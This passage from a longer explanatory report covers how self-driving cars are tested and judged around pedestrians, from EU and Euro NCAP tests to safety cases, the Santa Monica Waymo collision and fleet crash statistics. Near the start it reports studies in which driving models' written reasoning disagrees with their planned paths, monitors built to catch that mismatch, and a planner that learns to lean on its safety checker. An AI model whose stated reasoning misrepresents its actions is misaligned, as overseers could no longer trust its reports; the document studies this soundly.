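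The larger problem is that the planned path often doesn't match the model's explanation. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested ten models on rare scenes such as road closures, accidents and construction zones. Depending on the model, the stated and planned actions disagreed in 50 to 97% of scenes. Eight of the ten drove better when a simple program carried out the stated action instead of the planned path. The other two, Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor Alpamayo 2, planned best of all and did worse when made to follow their own explanations. Hiding the explanation from the part of the model that produces the path changed the results very little.

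These scenes show little about how well a model interprets pedestrians, but Theodoridis and colleagues found the same mismatch between text and path with people in the road. When they inserted a pedestrian, the text from both Alpamayo models nearly always changed to an instruction to slow or stop for that person, but in most cases the path did not slow the vehicle enough to avoid a collision.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, looked for the cause in Alpamayo 1.5. They could read the presence of an obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal signals. But the planned speed depended mostly on how fast the car had been going, and removing that history changed the plan roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of the model's explanations that included a need to stop from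 10% to 99%, but changed the planned distance by only 41 cm. In 13 of 24 simulated drives where the car had to brake to avoid a stopped car, it hit that car, even though it could keep replanning as it got closer.

Some evidence points the other way. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that inserting an instruction to brake into the reasoning of Alpamayo models shortened their paths, and inserting one to accelerate lengthened them. The effect is likely to be smaller on real roads, because the tests used simulator images that looked unlike the models' training data, which probably made the models rely more on the text.

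After an incident, a logged explanation such as "Slowing for the child" shows that the system registered the child, and the speed trace shows whether the car slowed. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that compare the two while the car is moving. Agreement doesn't prove the car is safe, since the explanation and the path can both be wrong. When they disagree about a person, the car could begin slowing gently while it replans.

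### Rules on top of a learned planner

A common safeguard is to let the network propose and a simpler program check:

1. The learned planner produces several paths, each with a score.
2. The checker tests each path against rules it can compute, such as the distance to people, a safety envelope like that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or the duty to wait for a school bus.
3. The car takes the highest-scoring path that passes.
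4. If none passes, it carries out a fallback, usually braking in its lane.

A rule about how close a finished path may come to a person applies equally well whatever produced the path, so a checker can apply it without analysing the network. Tesla calls its learned driving incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". That may be true of rules that dictate each manoeuvre, but it isn't true of this one.

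In a related design by Cercola and colleagues, a program pushes the path away from the obstacle while Alpamayo 1.5 is still generating it, rather than vetoing finished paths. With exact obstacle positions, the share of plans that ran into an obstacle fell from 58% to 14.5%, and collisions in the 24 drives that required braking fell from 13 to none. On new sites, the share fell from 65% to 12% with positions estimated from the model's own internal signals, compared with 6% with exact positions. Recognising obstacles reliably in unfamiliar surroundings remains unsolved.

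Any checker depends on accurate positions. If it takes its list of objects from the same software as the planner, it will also miss the crouching man. A separate list made from unclassified lidar or radar returns would include some objects that the cameras miss.

A checker also acts late. From 30 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.3 s needs about 20 m to stop with gentle braking of 2 m/s², and 7.5 m with hard braking. A checker that steps in only when hard braking is necessary lets the car approach a person at full speed for 12 m longer than a considerate driver would. The car stops before reaching the person, but the person may jump back, and a driver following closely may not stop in time. If the checker steps in earlier, it has to judge whether somebody is about to cross, and the network was meant to supply that judgement because it could not be written as rules.

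Rare false vetoes also add up. If the checker runs ten times a second and wrongly rejects every path once in a million checks, each car will brake unnecessarily about once in 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars in constant use would brake this way about 36 times an hour. Braking is also the wrong fallback in some situations, such as on a railway line or in front of an ambulance.

A network that trains with the checker switched on may learn to depend on it. If the checker always prevents the collision, the network isn't penalised for driving hard at the limit and saves time by doing so. Developers can deduct points for every veto during training, and on the road they can log each veto along with the path the network proposed. If the checker vetoes a planner more often after a software update, the planner has got worse, even if its collision record hasn't changed.

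## Testing before release

Someone other than the developer has to decide whether the car may drive without a human at the wheel. In Europe this is an approval authority, and inside a company it is usually a safety team. The most useful evidence would be a collision record, which doesn't exist yet, so the assessor has to rely on tests that stand in for real streets. The UN's Global Technical Regulation calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

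### Listing the situations

Testing starts with a scenario catalogue, a list of situations the car should be able to handle. The EU approves driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sorts scenarios into ordinary driving, critical situations and technical failures. A maker can fill the catalogue by asking experts what could go wrong or by sorting recorded traffic into types. Makers need both methods, because experts won't think of everything and recordings only include situations that have already happened.

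A catalogue can easily miss things, as the regulation's own examples show. The first list has pedestrians crossing inside or outside a crosswalk, or walking on the pavement or shoulder. It has animals standing in the lane, moving into or out of it, or staying in the next lane or on the shoulder. A second list matches events to responses, such as "yield, decelerate, stop" for a crossing pedestrian, but it has no response for an animal or a pedestrian on the pavement. Children appear only under automated parking, which calls for special attention to children and prams. These lists are a minimum, so an assessor should check what the maker has added.

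Each entry in a catalogue covers many cases. Suppose six factors vary when a child runs out: the car's speed, the child's speed, the distance between them, the vehicle hiding the child, the light and the road surface. With five values for each, there are 15,625 combinations. A set of 25 well-chosen tests can pair every value of each factor with every value of every other factor, which finds faults that need two conditions at once. If a fault needs three, such as a running child, a tall van and dusk, the 25 tests cover at most a fifth of the possible combinations of those three factors and will probably miss it. A simulator can run all 15,625, but only with the values people chose, so if the highest child speed is 2 m/s, no test includes a sprint.

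A maker may report that its car passed 98% of the catalogue, but this doesn't show how much of real traffic the catalogue leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, can help. The maker sorts recorded encounters into types, then divides the number of types that occurred exactly once by the total number of encounters. The result estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. If 10,000 encounters with pedestrians include 40 types that occurred once, that chance is 0.4%, so a car that meets 500 pedestrians a day would have about two encounters of a new type.

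A maker can reduce this figure without learning anything by sorting encounters into broader types. If "pedestrian crosses" is a single type, a man lowering a pram backwards off the kerb counts as familiar. The estimate also applies only to the places and times recorded, and recordings from August don't include the school run. An assessor should therefore have someone outside the company sort a sample of encounters, and check when and where the maker recorded them.

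### Dummies on a track

In track tests, a real car has to stop for a solid object. The table compares the EU's requirements with the current tests in the *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that rates new cars. These tests are for emergency braking in ordinary cars, but the EU regulation accepts Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance.

| Test | Car's speed | Dummy's speed | Result |
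|---|---|---|---|
| EU: pedestrian crossing in clear view | up to 60 km/h | up to 5 km/h | No collision |
| EU: cyclist crossing in clear view | up to 60 km/h | up to 15 km/h | No collision |
| EU: pedestrian or cyclist hidden at first | not fixed | not fixed | Impact at least 20 km/h slower |
| Euro NCAP: adult walking from the near side | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Graded |
| Euro NCAP: adult running from the far side | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Graded |
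| Euro NCAP: child from behind parked vehicles | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Graded |
| Euro NCAP: adult crossing as the car turns | 10–25 km/h | 5 km/h | Graded |

The EU regulation also has a formula for a pedestrian who suddenly starts to cross. The car must avoid hitting them if the time left before impact is at least

v/(2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

where v is the car's speed in m/s and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking. The extra quarter of a second allows for the brakes to start working and build up force. The threshold is 0.94 seconds at 30 km/h and 1.41 seconds at 50 km/h, or about 8 m and 20 m. It applies only if the car could see the person for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A car could therefore pass the woman with the phone at 50 km/h and comply, as long as it stopped whenever she stepped out 20 m or more ahead.

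Read literally, the rule for hidden pedestrians lets a car comply while doing much more harm than a car that fails. A car that approaches a parked van at 50 km/h and hits a pedestrian at 30 km/h complies because it has lost 20 km/h. A car that had already slowed to 25 km/h and hit the pedestrian at 10 km/h would fail because it had lost only 15 km/h. A limit on impact speed would avoid this.

The dummies also move slowly. Euro NCAP describes its child as running, but 5 km/h is walking pace. A rough calculation shows the effect on braking. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) puts the car 1 m from the parked vehicles, so if the car is 2 m wide, the child must cover 2 m from the vehicles' outer side to the middle of the car's path. The laboratory times the dummy so that an unbraked car would hit it. At 5 km/h the child takes 1.44 seconds to cover the 2 m, and a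 car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop before reaching the child from up to 57 km/h. If the child runs at 3 m/s, it takes 0.67 seconds, and the limit falls to about 18 km/h.

Euro NCAP has the manufacturer predict the car's result for every combination of test conditions, either from simulation or without giving evidence. For each pedestrian scenario, the laboratory then tests five combinations chosen at random. If a fifth of the predictions were wrong, those five tests would find no errors about a third of the time. When a result is worse than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the prediction stands if both succeed. A car that succeeds in 70% of runs would therefore get credit about 85% of the time. This may be good enough for a consumer rating, but a driverless car needs many runs of every combination, with all failures counted.

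The laboratory also adds one complication per scenario, picked at random from a list. A bin, a row of bollards or a waiting pedestrian may be near the dummy's path. The child may come out between two parked vehicles instead of in front of both. At night, an oncoming car's headlights may shine at the sensors. These variations make it harder to tune a car to one arrangement, although the list is public.

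Tests with dummies show whether a car can stop, but not whether it gives way well, because a dummy never looks up, hesitates or steps back. The EU's minimum list of track tests includes a moving ball, but no child who follows the ball several seconds later, and no animal. It also includes a useful test for unnecessary hard braking, in which the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. An assessor could add a soft toy cat to both the ball test and the braking test.

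The EU's newer rules for automated parking include a test that is closer to what happened to KitKat. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), testers place the "smallest relevant object" around a parked car, which must not set off until they remove it. But the regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and lets the manufacturer specify it. The definition doesn't cover cats, and a system that can't detect a crawling toddler could pass with a larger dummy.

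### Simulated streets

A simulator can repeat a dangerous crossing thousands of times without hurting anyone. In open-loop testing, the software drives through a recorded scene in which nobody responds to it, while in closed-loop testing the simulated people and vehicles react.

Recorded scenes contain real people and real sensor data, so they are good for checking whether and how early the software detects a child. They become unreliable once the software drives differently from the car that made the recording. Suppose that car slowed for a man and he crossed. If the new software version keeps its speed, the recorded man still walks out, and the simulator counts a collision that a real man would probably have avoided by waiting. If instead the recorded car drove past a waiting woman and the new version stops for her, she never crosses, so stopping only makes the new version seem slower.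 A speed difference of 1 m/s puts the car 3 m from its recorded position after three seconds, so an assessor should give little weight to anything after the first second or two.

Simulated pedestrians that react to the vehicle remove this problem, but the result then depends on how realistic their reactions are. Pedestrians who always jump back distort a test just as they distort training.

The European Commission requires manufacturers to show that a simulator is credible. They must compare it with physical tests, document its limits and keep every version that produced data for approval. UN rules also require test environments to meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). But comparisons with track tests mostly validate the simulated car. A simulator could reproduce every dummy test to within 1 km/h and still contain unrealistic people, because the dummies don't react to the car.

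The simulated people therefore need to be checked against recordings that the modellers didn't use. An assessor can compare how many people accept a three-second gap, how long they wait before stepping off, and how many stop halfway. The Iowa crossing experiment can be used to check simulated children, because cars should hit them about as often as they hit the participants in the same traffic. If cars hit the simulated six-year-olds on only 1% of crossings instead of 8%, those children are too careful to be much use for testing a car. Passing this check would not show whether simulated children react realistically to a car that slows down for them, because the cars in the experiment never did.

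Rare behaviour needs to be tested separately. For example, a maker can simulate 10,000 children running out, find that the car hits 2% of them, and multiply that rate by how often children run out on real streets to predict the number of collisions. If children run out five times as often as the maker estimated, the prediction will be a fifth of the true number, even if the simulator is perfectly accurate.

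### Examiners and panels

Human judges can assess qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether the car slowed early enough to reassure someone. The Department for Transport intends to use the British examiner-based framework first for commercial pilots, and expects it to support full authorisation later. In the Dutch proposal for motorway lane keeping, assessors compare the system's driving with categories drawn from several human driving standards.

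The drive taken by applicants for driving examiner jobs in Britain shows what such an assessment could include. DVSA's *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive* (2025), from the agency that runs Britain's driving tests, describes a drive of about 45 minutes on various roads. For about five of those minutes, candidates say aloud what they observe, how they rank the risks and what they plan to do. This commentary can reveal whether a candidate slowed because of the child or just by luck. Commentary from an automated car would be less informative, because the written reasoning of current driving models often doesn't match the path they choose. An examiner could instead check the car's log to see when it detected the child and when it began to slow.

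One test drive is a small sample of a car's behaviour. A learner's test takes 38 to 40 minutes, according to DVSA's *Car driving test*. If a child does something unexpected near the car once in every 20 hours of city driving, only about one 40-minute drive in 30 will include such an event. Because every car in a fleet can run the same software, examiners can combine the results of many drives, but even 60 drives would include only about two of these events. Examiners should also choose the route on the day, since a maker that knows it in advance can tune the car to it.

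Panels that rate recorded driving can concentrate on the rare cases. To keep the test fair, the clips shouldn't reveal whether a human or a computer was driving, and they should stop before the outcome so that it doesn't affect how raters judge the decision. Some clips should show the view from the kerb, because a gap that looks generous through the windscreen may look frightening to a pedestrian.

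An assessor also needs to know how often the judges agree. The Department for Transport's consultation paper gives no figure for this, and simple percentages can mislead. Suppose two examiners each pass 90 of the same 100 drives. If they chose their failures at random, they would still agree on about 82 drives (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 88, their agreement is only a third of the way from chance to perfect. Statisticians call this fraction Cohen's kappa. When it is low, a pass depends largely on which examiner was in the car. Clips on which raters split evenly are poor grounds for failing a car, but they show where the specification needs a clearer rule.

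### Everyday common sense instead of dilemmas

Much of the debate about the ethics of automated driving has been about whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a crash. These cases adapt the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several. *Towards common ethical and safe ‘behaviour’ standards for automated vehicles* (Papadimitriou, Farah and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and describes a simulation in which cars programmed with different ethical theories caused broadly similar numbers of deaths, but killed different people. Survey answers about such cases vary between cultures. The expert group advising the European Commission recommended moving away from these rare, fictional situations to questions of risk, data and responsibility.

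De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) argued in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* that driverless dilemmas are of little use to engineers and lawyers, and that passing a driving test is weaker evidence of common sense in a machine than in a person. They proposed replacing the dilemmas with realistic but still revealing situations, and including these in the testing of road rules.

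Testers could base such a test on KitKat's death. A helper puts a soft toy cat under the front corner of a stopped car, crouches to reach for it, then stands up and steps back. The car should stay where it is. A car that is merely slow to set off would also pass, so the test needs a control in which the same person crouches outside a shop across the street and the car should leave as usual. Another good test would use the ball that rolls under a parked car several seconds before a child follows it.

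A car can often respond sensibly in more than one way, so a test should pass the range of behaviour that competent drivers consider acceptable. Makers will train their cars on any test that becomes public, so a regulator could publish a few examples, keep the rest secret and retire each test after use.

### What supervised miles can prove

Makers also test on public roads with a human ready to take over. The earlier calculation for road deaths applies to any rare event. If the event has probability p per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. So after n miles without the event, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three.

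A maker that has driven a million supervised miles without hitting a child can conclude only that its cars probably hit fewer than one child per 333,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week could hit six children a week. The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing that a system meets this limit by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred test cars running day and night.

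If a human supervisor took over 50 times near children during testing, a clean record is partly due to the supervisor, and the maker has to simulate what would have happened otherwise. Most of the test miles may also be in places that do little to test how the vehicle behaves around pedestrians, children and animals. If one mile in 1,000 passes a school at closing time, a million miles include only 1,000 such miles.

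Road driving measures common events much better than rare ones. After 1,000 encounters at marked crossings, a maker knows its car's yielding rate to within about three percentage points. The drives also reveal new situations for the catalogue. The rule of three also applies to staged tests, so a car that passes 60 different common-sense tests in a row might still fail in 5% of similar situations.

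Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, said that the true test of these systems will come from operational experience (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). This is right for rare collisions, so the decision to release a system has to rest on a safety argument as well as on counts from testing.

### A safety case for a school at closing time

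The safety case sets out that argument. Britain's guidance for pilots, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case. An applicant that can't use one of the listed methods of assessment must explain why its alternative is equivalent. The UN's guidance on interpreting its rules is still a draft, scheduled for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

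For example, a maker might claim that its car hits a child less than once in 200,000 passes (an invented figure) when it drives past a particular school at closing time. The maker supports this claim in four steps.

| Step | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises closing time | School calendar stored in the map | The school closes early one day |
| It drives at 15 km/h or less, 1 m from parked vehicles | 600 supervised passes, none faster or closer | By the rule of three, it could still fail in 0.5% of passes |
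| A child runs out within 10 m ahead of it once in 2,000 passes | Film of 4,000 passing cars, with two such cases | Two cases are too few for a reliable rate |
| It avoids at least 99% of these children | 300 track runs with a child dummy, no collisions | Dummies are not children |

Multiplying the last two steps gives 1/2,000 × 1/100, or one collision in 200,000 passes. A car that passes the school ten times a day on 190 school days a year would have about one collision a century.

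The last step is the weakest. The dummies moved at 5 km/h, and the laboratory timed them to meet the middle of the car, which could easily stop for them. The calculation for the man behind the van also applies to a child who runs out at 3 m/s. A car doing 15 km/h, 1 m out, can't avoid a child who appears between 1.4 and 2.5 m ahead. If children are equally likely to appear anywhere in the 10 m, the car can't avoid 11% of them, not 1%. The rate becomes one collision in about 18,000 passes, or one a decade at this school. A fleet that passes 500 such schools equally often would have about 50 collisions a year.

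The corrected figure doesn't necessarily rule out release. The impacts would be at 15 km/h or less, and a human driver at the same speed who took 1.5 seconds to react would hit about 28% of the same children. But the claim as written is false, and the assessor should reject it. The maker could have its cars pass 2 m from the parked vehicles, which would cut the share of children hit from 11% to about 2%. Where the street is too narrow for that, the maker could remove it from the operational design domain at closing time and reroute the cars.

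## Judging collisions and fleet records after release

Suppose a regulator allows the invented fleet that passes 500 schools at closing time. The fleet would hit fewer children than human drivers travelling at the same speed, which is a good argument for keeping it on the road. But the cars would have missed most of the children they hit if they had passed a metre farther from the parked vehicles, and the parents of any child they hit could fairly say that a careful driver would have moved over.

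A good fleet record and a bad judgement on one collision can both be accurate, because they compare the car with different drivers. A crash rate compares the whole fleet with everyone else who drives there, including drunk drivers. A judgement on one collision compares the car with a careful driver in the same place at the same moment. The reverse can also happen. A car that always squeezes past parked vans may hit more people than one that keeps its distance, even if nobody could have stopped in time in any of its collisions.

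ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles, allows both comparisons. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo, a developer can set a ceiling on how often its cars behave dangerously, or require them to avoid every accident that a model of a competent and careful driver would avoid. Waymo combines the two so that it can detect poor driving in one kind of situation even when the average is good.

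### Model drivers

Investigators judge whether a careful driver would have avoided a collision by putting a reference driver model in the automated vehicle's place, letting it respond to what the other road user did, and checking whether it crashes.

The UN has used such a model since 2021 in Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways. The regulation forbids systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", as quoted in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "skilled and attentive" driver would have avoided it. Japan's delegation proposed the model, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023).

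The regulation's model driver notices a vehicle cutting in once it has drifted 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. Judging the risk takes 0.4 seconds, starting to brake takes another 0.75, and reaching full braking of about 7.6 m/s² takes 0.6 more. At 100 km/h, the car travels 32 m before the brakes begin to act. The model applies only when another vehicle cuts in, moves out of the lane or brakes ahead. Even in these situations, the line between avoidable and unavoidable collisions isn't fixed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared recorded traffic with simplified versions of the same events and found that the effect of simplifying depended on the situation, the driver model and the pass criterion.

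Waymo's model represents a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict, which the company abbreviates to NIEON. The driver's response time varies depending on when events stop matching what an attentive person would expect. Braking then increases steadily up to a maximum, much as in the Japanese model, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Waymo runs three versions (braking only, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps the best result, which gives the model an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose one.

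No human drives like this all the time, because everyone looks away now and then. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it had to respond to someone else's mistake. Before a release, Waymo requires its own system to do at least as well as the model across each group of related scenarios, though not in every scenario. The tests cover only urgent responses to another road user's surprising action, and don't check whether the car should have been going slower beforehand.

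### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the best-known collision to which Waymo has applied this model. At about 8:30 on a Friday morning, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of a Santa Monica elementary school, turned left into 24th Street and drove on with no one inside. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

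NHTSA's earlier account, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), described the child as running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB based its account on video from the car and from a school camera. In both accounts, the car was passing stationary vehicles outside a school while children were arriving.

She came from the car's left, so she was nearly across when its right headlight hit her. If she was moving at 3 m/s, she would have been clear of the car about a fifth of a second later.

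According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). These speeds allow a rough reconstruction. The other inputs, braking at 7 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 s for the car, are illustrative values from earlier examples.

1. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes (7.6² − 2.7²) / (2 × 7) = 3.6 m.
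2. The car covers 2.3 m in the 0.3 s before it brakes, so the girl came into view about 5.9 m ahead.
3. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes only 1.3 m, so the attentive human must have covered the other 4.6 m before braking, which takes 0.6 s.

Braking 0.3 s earlier therefore accounts for the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph. The figure would be 0.35 s with braking of 6 m/s² and 0.26 s with 8 m/s². The girl still benefited greatly, because a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

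The table repeats the calculation for other speeds and reaction times, assuming she always appears 5.9 m ahead. Earlier sections used 1.5 s as the reaction time of a careful human.

| Driver | Speed when she appears | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | 17 mph | 0.3 s | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Waymo's attentive human | 17 mph | 0.6 s | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Human with slower reactions | 17 mph | 1.5 s | Hits her at 17 mph |
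| Automated car | 15 mph | 0.3 s | Stops in 5.2 m |
| Automated car | 10 mph | 0.3 s | Stops in 2.8 m |
| Attentive human | 10 mph | 0.6 s | Stops in 4.1 m |
| Human with slower reactions | 10 mph | 1.5 s | Hits her at 10 mph |

The driver modelled in Regulation No. 157 would also have hit her at 17 mph, because the car would travel 8.7 m in the 1.15 s before that driver brakes. That model wasn't designed for pedestrians, however. The human benchmark for this collision could therefore be 14 or 17 mph, depending on which official or published model is used.

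The result for 15 mph is the most robust in the table. Stopping from 15 mph takes less distance than slowing from 17 to 6 mph, because 15² (225) is less than 17² − 6² (253). This holds for any braking and reaction time, as long as they are the same at both speeds. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, the car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

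### Caution before the child appeared

Waymo called its result a demonstration of the system's "material safety benefit". The safety engineer Koopman objected in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model measures only how the car reacted once the girl was visible. The human driver in Waymo's comparison also passes a line of stopped cars at 17 mph. Koopman argues that a careful and competent driver would already have slowed, because a child stepping out from between vehicles is ordinary there at drop-off time. Koopman makes the same criticism of Zoox, whose robotaxi hit an opening car door that month and which called the contact unavoidable, and asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open.

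The last row of the table, however, shows that a human who had slowed to 10 mph but took 1.5 s to react would have hit the girl harder than the Waymo did. That driver would have needed to be travelling at about 8 mph to hit her as gently. Waymo may therefore be right that its car did better than most careful people would have. The car was also travelling 8 mph below the limit.

But this defends only the outcome. The car could have avoided the collision by slowing to 10 mph, given its quick reactions, and it had no passenger to inconvenience. Passing a 35 m queue at that speed would have taken an extra three seconds. The British draft principles require a vehicle to respond to potential hazards, so its speed past the queue would count against it even if no human would have done better in the final second. Koopman has the stronger argument. Waymo's test method applies to surprising actions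 by others, and a child crossing outside a school at half past eight in the morning should not have surprised a careful driver.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they obey speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. The document opening the inquiry contains no findings. In its March account, the NTSB gave no probable cause but said it intends to issue safety recommendations.

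### Waymo's pedestrian record

One collision can't show how often a fleet hits people. Waymo publishes a running comparison of its fleet with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Over that distance, they were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the 93 expected of average human drivers. They were in nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with an expected 65.

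Seven crashes is a small count, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. If the figure of 93 is exact and only chance affects the count of seven, the 95% interval is 2.8 to 14.4 crashes, which means a true reduction of between about 84% and 97%.

The 93 is an estimate. Waymo's researchers take the number of police-reported injury crashes involving passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same counties and divide it by the miles people drove on those roads. They raise the result because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Then they adjust for where in each city Waymo drives, since denser districts have more crashes, and multiply by Waymo's mileage. Without the correction for unreported crashes, which is the easiest step to doubt, the expected number falls to about 63, but Waymo's reduction is still 89%. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and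 does not adjust for time of day. The method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

The benchmark is the average driver, not the competent and careful driver of the legal standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. To match Waymo, they would have to injure pedestrians about a thirteenth as often as the average driver does. They may be much safer than average, but 13 times safer seems unlikely, so the record is good evidence that the fleet as a whole injures fewer pedestrians than careful drivers would.

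Independent researchers have confirmed part of this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the description of each incident and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

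Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. That is 0.24 times the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 1.69, so the data are consistent with anything from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more. Three crashes involved cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, with a similarly wide interval. These results neither contradict Waymo's nor confirm its pedestrian figure. Waymo's results cover more than five times the distance and count injuries instead of police-reportable crashes. Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo supplied.

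Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies, because those companies publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which works for every company that files reports but can't show how often any of them crashes.

### What a crash rate leaves out

A fleet can have a low overall injury rate and still drive badly in one situation. Koopman thinks the available data suggest that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than humans around school buses, which the company disputes. Even if Koopman is right, this would not have affected the injury rate so far, because none of the cars that illegally passed a bus hit anyone.

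It is also hard to tell from the rate who bears the remaining risk. Suppose children would normally account for nine of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes. If three of the seven people Waymo hit were children, the reduction for children would be only about 67%, but three crashes are too few to be confident in that figure. To check that a fleet has not shifted risk towards one group, regulators will need either data from many more miles or a more common event to count.

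Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the police data, so its comparison leaves out some harm. It omits crashes like the one in Denver, where a Waymo stopped abruptly and the vehicles behind it crashed into one another. It would also omit a cyclist hit by another car while swerving round a robotaxi that had stopped in a bike lane to save its passengers a short walk. In Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, Christopher White of the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition said that Waymos stop in bike lanes all the time, and that the company considers it "too high a bar" to expect otherwise because customers want to get out there.

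Critics add that a fall in crashes per mile doesn't help if robotaxis add miles. David Zipper, a journalist, told Streetsblog that they may draw people away from public transport. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. That is mistaken, because the effect depends on how many of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. A robotaxi mile carries about 7.5% of the pedestrian injury risk of an average human-driven mile, so pedestrian injuries fall if more than about one robotaxi mile in 13 replaces a human-driven one. A fall is much more likely than a rise, even with many empty trips, but a robotaxi that replaces only walking and bus rides adds risk however well it drives.

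Streetsblog also points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, which is a rise of 0.4%, not the 2.6% it reports. City totals can't settle the question either way, because people drove about 4,400 miles for every driverless Waymo mile in the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied. Even a perfect fleet would have made no visible difference to those totals.

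Pedestrian injuries are too rare to show quickly whether a software update has made the cars worse. Seven crashes in 271 million miles is one in about 39 million, or one about every 19 weeks for a fleet driving 2 million miles a week. If an update tripled the rate, around eight pedestrians would be injured in a year instead of three, and there would still be only about a 70% chance of a count high enough to rule out bad luck.

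### Close calls

Close calls happen more often than injuries, but hardly anyone counts them systematically. CNN's June 2026 investigation probably has the most extensive public collection. According to Maxwell, its reporters drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. San Francisco residents described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and cyclists. Many of the other incidents did not involve pedestrians, such as those in which cars entered flooded streets or held up emergency crews. One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with Waymos blocking a bike lane.

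The collection is good evidence that these failures occur but poor evidence of how often. Waymo's reply that they are rare has the same weakness, because it compares only the known incidents with all rides. Suppose CNN's material includes 200 frightened pedestrians. If one in five frightened pedestrians complains, there were 1,000, or one per 271,000 miles. If one in 50 complains, there were 10,000, and at that rate a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would frighten about 74 people a week.

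Waymo could narrow this range by checking how many of the close calls in its logs for one city led to a complaint. No regulator requires it to do this. According to Maxwell, Arizona legislators proposed that companies report near misses, but the bill failed.

Any such duty would need a definition. One option is to record how hard the car had to brake when a person first came into its path:

b = v² / (2 × (s − v·t))

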